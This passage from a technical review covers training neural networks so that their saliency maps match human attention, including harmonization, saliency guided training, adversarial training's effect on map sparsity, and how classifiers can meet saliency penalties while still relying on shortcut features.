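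The loss directly rewards this agreement, so the increase mainly shows that the optimisation worked and carried over to new images. A further experiment compared the networks' decisions with people's. In it, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to judge whether a photo showed an animal. Each photo showed between 1% and 100% of its most important pixels, as ranked by Clicktionary players, on a background of noise. The harmonized ViT's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, while the ordinary ViT needed more of the image. The loss did not reward this similarity, so it is good evidence that training changed which pixels the network could use, although the test favours a network that has learned to rely on the pixels people click.

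### Later tests of harmonized networks

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, trained 14 networks with the harmonizer and studied how attacks on them work. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, one per class, they searched for the smallest change that altered the prediction. On average, this change had a length of 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The harmonized network was 14% more accurate on unaltered images.

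They also compared the location of these changes with the ClickMe maps. Successful attacks on harmonized networks were concentrated more on features that people use, such as a monkey's face, than attacks on any other network. This is not very surprising, because an attack follows the gradient of the loss, and the harmonizer had trained the gradient to be strongest on those features. The size of the changes is more informative, because training on standardised maps does not reward small gradients. However, the search took only three steps per attack, and a longer search might have found smaller changes.

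Other researchers have asked whether harmonized networks resemble people in other ways. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) describes training six networks with the same recipe to model the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared people and networks on tasks that involve learning from images. Harmonization raised the networks' accuracy on average but made only some of them more similar to people. A network can thus rely on the same parts of an image as people do without representing images in the same way.

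### Expert gaze on birds

Gong and colleagues used maps of where bird experts looked while identifying species. They avoided double backpropagation by altering the training images. Let $a_i$ be the experts' attention to pixel $i$ and $g_i$ the loss gradient there. Each pixel gets a weight and a shift:

$$w_i = \tfrac12\max_j a_j - a_i, \qquad \delta_i = 2\epsilon\, w_i\, g_i.$$

The network then trains on the shifted image. For small shifts, its loss is approximately

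$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + 2\epsilon\sum_i w_i\,g_i^2.$$

If the highest attention value is 1, a pixel that nobody looked at has a weight of $0.5$, so training penalises its squared gradient. The pixel the experts looked at most has a weight of $-0.5$, so training rewards a large gradient there. Ross and colleagues had rejected this kind of reward, but Gong and colleagues found that adding it made the maps match the experts' gaze better than using the penalty alone.

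The table shows the percentage overlap between the highest-scoring pixels of the saliency map and those of the gaze map, for different strengths of the method.

| Strength $\epsilon$ | Overlap of top 5% | Overlap of top 10% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| 0.1 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 67.5 |
| 0.5 | 38.7 | 45.6 | 66.6 |
| 1 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 65.0 |

At the highest strength, half of the top 5% of pixels matched the experts', and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Most of the smaller improvements in matching came with a drop in accuracy of about a point. The ordinary network's maps covered the whole bird, while the experts concentrated on one part, such as the head. The rest of the body may contain information that helps the network but that an expert doesn't need, which would explain why imitating the experts made the network slightly less accurate.

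### Saliency guided training

Human maps are expensive to collect, and most datasets don't have any. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, proposed a method that needs only the ordinary labels. Their idea is that a network should give the same answer when someone scrambles the inputs that its own gradient ranks lowest. Each training step works as follows:

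1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input $X$.
2. Select the $k$ features with the lowest gradients.
3. Replace them to make a masked input $\tilde X$. In images and time series, the replacements are random values from the feature's range. In text, the last highly ranked word takes the place of each low-ranked word, so the sentence keeps its length.
4. Run the network on both inputs and update the weights to reduce the loss

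$$L\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities for the masked input differ from those for the original, and is zero when they are equal. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 in all experiments and chose $k$ for each dataset. For example, digits on a black background allow a large $k$.

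Their formula sorts the gradient entries by signed value, so taken literally, it masks the most negative entries first. But the text describes the masked features as unimportant, which fits a ranking by absolute value better.

Saliency guided training uses the input gradient only to choose which features to mask, and then treats the mask as fixed. It doesn't minimise a saliency loss, so it needs no double backpropagation.

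The method still affects the gradient indirectly. For two classes with a logit difference $z$, a small change $\Delta z$ makes the divergence approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta z)^2.$$

If $z$ is nearly linear and the replacements behave like random noise, this amounts to a squared gradient penalty on only the masked features, which the network already uses least. In practice the replacements are often large, so it also tests the network's behavior further from the image than a gradient penalty does.

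This can strengthen a model's reliance on a shortcut. Take the model $z = x_1 + 3x_2$, where both features are 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and suppose that $x_2$ is the shortcut. The gradient for $x_1$ is smaller, so the method masks $x_1$. Changing $x_1$ from 1 to −1 at the input $(1,\ 1)$ lowers $z$ from 4 to 2 and gives a divergence of about 0.07. The model $z = 4x_2$ predicts equally well on the original data, and its divergence is zero because it ignores $x_1$. Training thus moves the network towards using only the shortcut, and the map becomes cleaner.

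Saliency guided training takes considerably more time and memory than ordinary training. For a CIFAR-10 network, ordinary training took 118 epochs of 24 seconds each, or about 47 minutes. Saliency guided training took 124 epochs of 75 seconds each, or about two and a half hours, and needed twice the memory because it stores both versions of each batch.

### What the masking achieved

After saliency guided training, maps for photographs of objects and birds had less speckle in the background. On MNIST, the researchers blacked out the highest-ranked pixels and measured accuracy. With every saliency method they tried, accuracy fell faster after saliency guided training, so the top-ranked pixels mattered more to the new network.

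They ran this test only on MNIST, where black is known to be uninformative. When they filled the removed pixels with the average colour, or retrained the network as Hooker and colleagues do, the same maps produced different curves. They concluded that removal tests may be unreliable on datasets without a known neutral background.

The text experiments used two measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the highest-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. The time-series experiments used ten purpose-built synthetic datasets with known informative values and measured how much better than random a map was at finding those values. The table shows some of the results for plain gradient maps.

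| Test | Better if | Ordinary training | Saliency guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | higher | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | lower | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI), comprehensiveness | higher | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI), sufficiency | lower | 0.420 | 0.387 |
| Fact checking (FEVER), comprehensiveness | higher | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| Time series, convolutional network, precision | higher | 0.106 | 0.168 |
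| Time series, LSTM, precision | higher | −0.113 | −0.119 |
| Time series, transformer, precision | higher | −0.054 | −0.062 |

The better sufficiency scores are weak evidence, because the network was trained to keep its answer when low-ranked words are removed. Comprehensiveness is a fairer test, and it improved clearly for film reviews and slightly elsewhere.

The time-series results depended on the type of network. They improved for convolutional networks. For transformers, the precision of gradient maps remained worse than random, and Integrated Gradients became slightly less precise. For the LSTM, which reads a series one step at a time, plain gradients became no more precise, while Integrated Gradients became more precise but remained slightly worse than random. In a separate test, the LSTM's maps favoured the most recent steps after ordinary training, but not after saliency guided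 training.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) applies a version with adaptive masking to medical images. Newer methods change how the mask is chosen or what the network must do besides ignoring the mask. *AttnGen* (2026), a method for classifying DNA sequences, keeps the masking and the divergence term but replaces the gradient with a small attention module. The module learns to weight the letters of the sequence and ranks them during the forward pass. This avoids an extra backward pass in every step and the instability that can come with it, but the resulting weights are not input gradients.

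Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) argue in *SaliencyDecor* that when several of a network's internal features carry the same information, the gradient spreads over all of them and the map blurs. They keep the gradient but rescale and mix the features, 64 at a time, to make them uncorrelated, and penalise any correlation that remains. They also mask the lowest-ranked 25% of inputs.

In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, saliency guided training lowered accuracy from 94.59% to 92.77%, although Ismail and colleagues had reported no loss of performance. Removing correlations without masking lowered it much further, to 81.40%, while the full new method raised it to 95.12%. On bird photos, accuracy was 93.6% with ordinary training, 94.3% with saliency guided training and 95.2% with the new method.

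The evidence that the maps themselves improved is weaker. On MNIST, accuracy fell faster than with saliency guided training or ordinary training when the researchers removed the top-ranked pixels (the area under the curve was 3,707, compared with 4,459 and 5,353). For photographs, they show only example maps. Their version for vision transformers combines the classification loss with the correlation penalty and has no masking term, so its small gain in accuracy is not evidence for or against masking.

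### Why adversarial training gives sparse maps

Adversarial training was designed to protect networks against attacks, and its effect on saliency maps was a surprise. Instead of the original image, the network trains on the worst version of it in which no pixel value has changed by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\Big].$$

Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to input value $i$. For a small $\epsilon$, the loss is nearly linear around the image:

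$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

Each value has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise every term of the sum separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = \epsilon$, and if it is negative, the best choice is $\delta_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the term contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$, and therefore

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\sum_i|g_i|.$$

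With the gradient $(3, -2, 0.5)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst change is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, which raises the loss by about $0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.55$. Training on worst-case images therefore approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the sum of a Simple Gradient map of the loss, without double backpropagation. The approximation error grows with the square of $\epsilon$, so the argument is weaker for large attacks.

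A linear model shows why this makes maps sparse. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 and the score be $w\cdot x$, so that a prediction is right when $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive. The worst attack lowers this quantity by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Let $m_i$ be the average of $y\,x_i$, and suppose that each weight has the same sign as its $m_i$. After the attack, feature $i$ contributes on average

$$|w_i|\,\big(|m_i| - \epsilon\big).$$

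If $\epsilon = 0.1$, a feature with $|m_i| = 0.5$ is still useful, but one with $|m_i| = 0.05$ now does more harm than good, so its best weight is zero. An ordinary classifier can gain accuracy by adding up thousands of such weak features, each of which leaves a small mark on the saliency map, but under adversarial training using them no longer helps.

The penalty depends on how the attacker's change to the image is limited. If the change can have a Euclidean length of up to $\epsilon$, the loss rises by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. This also penalises large gradients, but it favours spreading the weight over correlated inputs, much as the squared penalty does.

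The derivation concerns the gradient of the loss, so with cross-entropy it also covers maps of the correct class's probability. Logit maps can differ.

### A theorem from October 2026

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this argument beyond linear models. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. The training objective is

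$$\hat R(f) + \epsilon\,\widehat{TV}_\epsilon(f) + \lambda\,R_{WD},$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss and $R_{WD}$ is weight decay. The middle term takes each training example and adds the furthest that the output can move towards the wrong label when the input changes by at most $\epsilon$. For some losses, this objective is the same as adversarial training. For cross-entropy it is a close variant.

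The theorem describes a limit in which the number of examples $n$ and the number of hidden units go to infinity while $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. Both $\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ must shrink slowly enough, and at the same rate, so that $\lambda/\epsilon$ approaches a positive number $\alpha$. For example, the network could have $n$ hidden units, with $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$. The theorem also assumes that the data have a continuous density, that inputs can occur in every part of the input region, and that some function of the type such networks represent achieves the lowest possible expected loss.

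Under these conditions, some sequence of ever larger trained networks converges to a function that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

among all the functions with the lowest expected loss. Here $\mu$ is the density of the data, and $\|\nabla f\|_1$ is the sum of absolute input gradients. The last factor, the Barron semi-norm, measures how much weight decay even an infinitely wide network would need to represent $f$. So if several classifiers are equally good, the limit is the one with the best balance of small absolute gradients and low complexity.

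The theorem explains how training chooses among functions that tie for the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy doesn't allow such ties because it is strictly convex, so at most one function can have the lowest expected value. Ties can occur with the absolute error $|f - y|$ where both labels are equally likely. Lunk and colleagues' toy dataset has a square in the middle where each label has a probability of 50%. Inside it, the adversarially trained network's boundaries were parallel to the axes, so the gradient involved only one of the two inputs. When the researchers limited the attack by its Euclidean length instead, the boundaries ran diagonally.

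For deep networks trained with cross-entropy, the small-$\epsilon$ approximation and the experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the sum of absolute gradients and left more entries close to zero, both in an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and in a 50-layer one on ImageNet. Even a small attack limit had this effect, with almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

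Counting entries below a fixed threshold can mislead, since dividing every gradient by ten also pushes more of them below it. The researchers therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall size. For a gradient with $d$ entries it is

$$\frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1},$$

which equals 1 when a single entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries have the same absolute value. It rose with the attack limit on both datasets. In networks with one hidden layer that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem.

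Two further experiments support the explanation. Training on attacks with a Euclidean limit made the network more robust and changed the size of the gradient, but didn't raise its Hoyer sparsity. Stronger weight decay hardly affected sparsity either. Most entries in the maps of adversarially trained networks are extremely small, but very few are exactly zero, so the maps are not sparse in the strict sense.

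### Are clearer maps more faithful?

Except for *AttnGen*, these methods do not change how the map is defined. It is still the exact gradient of the network that made the prediction, so it measures sensitivity as accurately as before. The methods could make the map a better picture of what the prediction depended on, which is how people usually read it.

Some results suggest that adversarial training can make saliency maps clearer. In Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST test, the maps of adversarially trained networks marked the digit and left out the meaningless pattern. Gong and colleagues used synthetic images with three known regions: an irrelevant background, an area that shows only where the object is, and the features that determine its class. After adversarial training, the share of class-determining features that the maps marked rose from 44% to 65%, and the share of other pixels marked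 by mistake fell from 10.2% to 4.7%. However, precision and recall both fell when the scoring also gave credit for marking the object's location, because the sparser maps left out that less important area along with the background.

They also repeated Shah and colleagues' comparison on ImageNette, training some new networks on a map's highest-ranked pixels and others on its lowest-ranked pixels. A larger difference in accuracy between the two groups of networks means a better ranking. The Gini index in the table measures sparsity, and all figures are percentages.

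| Training | Sparsity (Gini) | Difference in accuracy | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 56.7 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 62.0 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 65.5 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial with patches, $\epsilon = 1.00$ | 52.7 | 0.40 | 83.8 |

The mildest adversarial training improved all three measures. With stronger attacks, the maps kept getting sparser, but the pixel ranking worsened again and accuracy dropped by more than ten points. The variant in the last row was meant to produce connected patches instead of single pixels. Its maps were sparser than the ordinary network's but their pixel ranking was worse, so sparsity is a poor guide to whether a map marks the right pixels.

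*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports a similar split for plain gradient maps. The removal score in this table measures how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and higher is better. Each cell lists the result for ordinary training, then for adversarial training.

| Measure | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (Gini) | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.51, 0.53 |
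| Removal score | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Accuracy (%) | 89.9, 79.9 | 90.9, 80.5 | 96.3, 70.8 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on two datasets, while the removal score barely changed. The maps also changed less when noise was added to the image. Relative to changes in the logits, though, they varied more. The measure may account for part of this increase, since adversarial training makes the logits change less, so the same change in a map counts as larger.

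The same researchers showed maps from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary networks to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered images, and their maps were only about as faithful as those from ordinary networks. Adding a smoothing step inside the network raised trust slightly further, to 3.14, and 58% of the students found those maps the easiest to understand. The removal score on ImageNette also improved with smoothing, from 0.13 to 0.19, so maps that people find clearer can also be more faithful.

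Adversarial training can also make the map for a wrong class look orderly. Lunk and colleagues computed maps of a hummingbird photo for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". These maps were sparser and more structured for adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary network, as was the map for the correct class. Someone who saw only the goldfish map would have no reason to suspect that the photo contained no goldfish.

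For human-looking maps, the answer depends on whether the network's behaviour changes along with its gradient. The animal experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests that it did for the harmonized ViT. Even then, a map has limited use. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that saliency maps helped real users spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Fel considers two possible reasons. Networks may rely on features that make no sense to people, which harmonization tries to correct. Or the maps may contain too little information, because they show where in an image a network responds but not which features it responds to. A bright patch on a bird's head, for instance, could reflect the shape of the beak or the colour of the feathers, and training the map to match an expert's gaze doesn't reveal which.

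## How can a model meet a saliency target and still rely on the wrong feature?

A saliency loss measures the derivatives of one chosen output at the training inputs. Training can make these derivatives small on a shortcut, or small compared with the rest of the map, while the predictions still depend on the shortcut. This can happen because the function is flat only at the training inputs, the whole gradient has changed size, or the model has become more confident.

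### Flat at every training value

Suppose that a shortcut $t$ is always 0 or 1 in the training data, like a hospital's tag that is either absent from an X-ray or present. Take the function

$$f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3, \qquad f'(t) = 6t(1-t).$$

The function $f$ has zero slope at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, yet it rises from 0 to 1 between them. A classifier with the logit difference $z = 8f(t) - 4$ gives the first class a probability of 0.018 without the tag and 0.982 with it. The prediction depends only on the tag, yet a Simple Gradient map gives the tag a score of zero on every training image. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is therefore also zero, whatever its weight $\lambda_1$.

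A linear model can't behave this way, because its slope is the same everywhere. A ReLU network with two hidden units can:

$$r(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2t - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2t - 1.5).$$

Both units are off at $t = 0$ and on at $t = 1$, where their slopes of 2 and −2 cancel. The first unit is on alone only between $t = 0.25$ and $t = 0.75$, where the output climbs from 0 to 1.

A model has the most scope to do this when the shortcut takes few distinct values. The grey square in Decoy MNIST has only ten shades in the training images, so a network could use the shade to predict the digit through a staircase function that is flat at each shade, where its gradient would be zero. But the penalty restored full accuracy on that dataset, so networks don't always learn such a staircase. If the shades had varied continuously, a network with zero gradient at every training image would have had almost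 no scope to use one.

### How smoothing closes the gap

A limit on how fast the slope can change also limits this kind of dependence. If the second derivative of $f$ is at most $M$ in absolute value and the slope is zero at 0 and 1, the slope can reach at most $M/2$ at the midpoint, so the output can change by at most $M/4$. For a change of 1, $M$ must be at least 4. For the classifier above, whose logit difference changes by 8, $M$ must be at least 32.

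Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, made a related argument for a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Fitting it to data gives an average function that passes through or near the data points. They considered a regression problem with two inputs, where $x_2$ is the shortcut, and measured the similarity of two inputs by

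$$k(x, \tilde x) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Big).$$

The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far an input must move along feature $i$ before the function can change much. Both values of $\theta_i^{-2}$ have the same Gamma prior, with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ means long length scales and smooth functions.

Their first theorem assumes that the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is exactly zero at every training point, as if a gradient penalty had worked perfectly. Moving $x_2$ by $\delta$ then changes the fitted function by

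$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ gives the rate of growth and leaves out constants. The way to make the right-hand side small is to make $\alpha/\beta$ small, which smooths the function along the relevant feature as well. Separate priors for the two features would avoid this side effect, but Heo and colleagues point out that deep networks have no separate smoothness setting for each feature. Weight decay, the usual tool, acts on all of them.

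The inequality can't hold for every dataset. If all the labels are zero, for example, the fitted function is zero everywhere and $x_2$ has no effect. The theorem is more convincing as an account of how the remaining dependence on $x_2$ scales with smoothness.

A second theorem covers training that keeps the loss low when the shortcut changes. Let $C$ be the largest distance, measured along $x_2$, from any possible input to the nearest input with a loss below some small threshold. Then

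$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}\,f_{\max},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input to its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value. If the loss is low for every input, $C$ is zero and the bound rules out any dependence on the shortcut, with no need for smoothness. However, $C$ describes the outcome of training, and nobody can know beforehand that training will make it small.

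Heo and colleagues also studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose gradient on the irrelevant features is zero at the training points. Moving those features switches some units on or off, which breaks the cancellation, as in $r(t)$ above. The upper limit on the resulting change grows with the distance moved and with the sum of the squared weights. The paper presents this as the exact rate of growth, but its proof establishes only the upper limit. Large weights therefore allow the network to depend on the irrelevant features but don't guarantee that it does.

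A small experiment shows the effect in a trained network. The data had two features, and only the horizontal one was meant to matter, so the ideal decision boundary was a pair of vertical lines. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical beside every training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened it. Training on perturbed inputs produced nearly vertical lines without weight decay.

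### Training on perturbed inputs

The perturbation method leaves the gradient out of the loss and changes the irrelevant features directly. With the mask $A$ marking those features, it minimises

$$\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \gamma\max_{|\epsilon_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x + \epsilon\odot A),\, y\big).$$

The second term is the highest loss that can result from changing each marked feature by up to $\kappa$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. In the X-ray example with $\kappa = 1$, removing the tag from a correctly classified image raises the loss from 0.018 to 4.018, so this term captures the dependence on the tag that the gradient penalty missed.

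Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so Heo and colleagues compared three substitutes:

- **Random noise:** they average the loss over several random changes.
- **Adversarial search:** they take seven gradient steps towards a higher loss.
- **Interval bounds:** they pass a whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and compute a range that is certain to contain the output.

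For $r(t)$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1.5. This bound is looser than the true range of 0 to 1, but it includes the whole rise between the two flat ends. The bounds get looser in deeper networks, and Heo and colleagues recommend intervals only for networks with fewer than four layers.

They tested the methods on four datasets. In their version of Decoy MNIST, which is harder than the original, a colour that reveals the digit fills half of each image, and the two halves swap places at random. The plant dataset has photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, which ordinary networks classify partly by the nutrient solution in the background. In the skin-lesion dataset, half of the benign images contain a coloured patch. Salient ImageNet provides masks for ordinary photographs, and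 they used about 600 of these photographs from six classes.

The first three columns of the table show each network's accuracy, in per cent, on the group of images where it did worst. The last column shows relative core sensitivity, which compares the damage from noise in the relevant region with the damage from noise in the irrelevant one. A higher score is better, and the maximum is 100.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin lesions | Salient ImageNet |
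|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
| Adversarial search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| Adversarial search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

On the leaf images, adversarial search and interval bounds beat the gradient penalty by 6 to 10 points. The skin-lesion results vary so much between runs that the smaller differences mean little. The gradient penalty also lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%, while raising it on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%.

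The leaf experiment is the clearest case of a network that has good saliency maps but still depends on the background. After training with the gradient penalty, the SmoothGrad maps of three example images were bright only on the leaf. But with very strong noise in the background, the network's average accuracy was 56.1%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 55.8%. A network trained with both the penalty and adversarial search reached 67.5%. Noise this strong moves the images far outside the training data, where a gradient penalty has no direct influence.

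A penalty on Integrated Gradients reached an average accuracy of only 26.7% on the harder Decoy MNIST, compared with 72.5% for the plain gradient penalty. Integrated Gradients might be expected to avoid the problem, because with a baseline of 0 its path crosses the steep part of the function. The paper doesn't explain why it did worse, but the result shows that an attribution method that is better in theory isn't necessarily a better training signal.

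### Where perturbations fall short

Perturbation training gets harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression in which $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target $y$ in the training data. The one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives the weights

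$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $K = 10$ and one irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.91. With 1,000 irrelevant features, it gets 0.01 and the irrelevant ones together get 0.99. Each irrelevant feature is a noisy copy of the answer, so the model can average over all 1,000 and the noise cancels out.

A squared gradient penalty has the same weakness. Training a linear model on noisy inputs acts as such a penalty, so a penalty of strength 1 gives the same weights. Each irrelevant pixel's gradient is only about 0.001, and the 1,000 squares also sum to only about 0.001. The penalty's strength must grow in proportion to $D$ to keep the total weight on the irrelevant pixels constant. An exact search for the worst change would do better, because it would shift all 1,000 pixels the same way and their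 effects would add up. But finding the worst combination of many pixels is difficult in a deep network, and training against a poor approximation can leave the dependence in place.

The skin lesion results show how much the approximation can matter. Painting over the coloured patches in benign images with each image's mean colour reduced accuracy on those images from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with adversarial search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with interval bounds. Both networks clearly still used the patch, but the size of the gap between them is uncertain because these averages come from three runs, with standard deviations of about 17 points after the removal.

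The methods also differ in training time. On the skin lesions, training took 2.3 times as long as usual with the gradient penalty, 2.2 times with interval bounds and 4.9 times with adversarial search. Adding the gradient penalty to interval bounds raised the figure to 3.5, and adding it to adversarial search raised it to 7.0.

The neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues can also cover the gap between training values, but only if the neighbourhoods are wide enough. The function $r(t)$ is flat within 0.25 of both 0 and 1, so a search within 0.2 of each training value would find no slope. For text, Ghitu and colleagues replace whole words, so they don't have to choose a distance.

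In an experiment on film reviews, every positive training review began with the added word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". Each test review had one of the two words inserted at random. The gradient at the embedding of "spielberg" describes the effect of tiny changes that don't reach any other word, but the shortcut depends on the full change from one word to the other. Ordinary training gave 0.1% accuracy on the worst group of reviews. Penalizing the gradient at the original words raised this to 64.7%, and penalizing it at the replacements that gave the largest gradients raised it to 83.0%, although both figures varied widely between runs.

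### Shrinking the whole gradient

The combined methods succeeded on the harder Decoy MNIST, which is surprising because neither part did well alone. To explain this, Heo and colleagues measured the length of the gradient on the decoy half of the training images, and its ratio to the length on the digit half. The table gives the medians.

| Training | Length on the decoy | Decoy relative to digit |
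|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 |
| Interval bounds | 6.7 | 0.05 |

The gradient penalty did almost 3,000 times better than interval bounds when measured by the gradient's length on the decoy, but five times worse when measured by the ratio. It had also reduced the gradient on the digit, and Heo and colleagues think that it smoothed the function too much. With interval bounds, the network relied mainly on the digit but still responded strongly to the decoy. Combining the two methods made both the length and the ratio low.

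A model can lower an unnormalised saliency penalty by shrinking its logits, without reducing the shortcut's share of the map. Suppose the absolute gradient adds up to 2 on the shortcut and 8 on everything else. Halving all the logits reduces these totals to 1 and 4. An absolute penalty on the shortcut falls by half and a squared one by three quarters, but the shortcut's share is still 20% and every image keeps its predicted class. Halving the logits also raises the cross-entropy, from 0.018 to 0.127 for an image whose correct logit is 4 above the other, but if the penalty is weighted strongly enough, its fall outweighs that increase.

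In a linear classifier, the easiest way to reduce the penalty would be to lower only the shortcut's weight. In a deep network, the relevant features and the shortcut pass through many of the same weights, so it is often easiest to shrink those shared weights. Ghitu and colleagues found a likely case of this on skin lesions. Their version of the 2017 loss had the lowest score of eight methods on a measure that compares how much the gradient could vary in the masked and unmasked regions, where lower is better. But the variation had fallen more than 200-fold in both regions. The network had become insensitive to the lesion as well as the patch, and its average accuracy across groups was 72.5%, compared with 82.0% after ordinary training.

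*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) objects to penalties in general because penalizing a model for relying on the wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach it the right ones. It suggests removing a known shortcut from the data and training on the clean version instead, which is simpler when the shortcut can be removed without damaging the rest of the input.

### Normalised targets

Dividing the map by its sum stops a network from lowering the loss by shrinking every gradient, but it also lets the network lower the loss by raising the gradient outside the shortcut. If the shortcut's gradient stays at 2 while the gradient outside it rises from 8 to 38, the shortcut's share falls from $2/10$ (20%) to $2/40$ (5%), even though the output responds to the shortcut as strongly as before.

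Sometimes this is a real improvement. If the larger gradient comes from stronger evidence for the right class, a change in the shortcut is less likely to reverse the prediction. But the network could also add the term $15(x_3 - x_4)$ to its output, where $x_3$ and $x_4$ are neighbouring pixels outside the mask that had no effect before. This adds 30 to the total gradient. If the two pixels nearly always have the same value, the term is close to zero, so the predictions depend on the shortcut as much as before.

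The derivative of a normalised map shows both routes. Write $m_i = |g_i|$ for the absolute gradient of input $i$, $T = \sum_j m_j$ for the total and $s_i = m_i/T$ for the share. By the quotient rule,

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial m_i} = \frac{T - m_i}{T^2} = \frac{1-s_i}{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial m_k} = -\frac{m_i}{T^2} = -\frac{s_i}{T} \quad (k\neq i).$$

Adding these up over all the masked inputs gives the derivatives of their combined share $S$:

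$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial m_k} = \begin{cases}(1-S)/T & \text{if } k \text{ is masked,}\\ -S/T & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

With totals of 2 for the masked entries and 8 for the others, the derivatives are 0.08 and −0.02, so gradient descent lowers the masked entries and raises the others. The derivative with respect to the overall scale is zero, because $2 \times 0.08 - 8 \times 0.02 = 0$.

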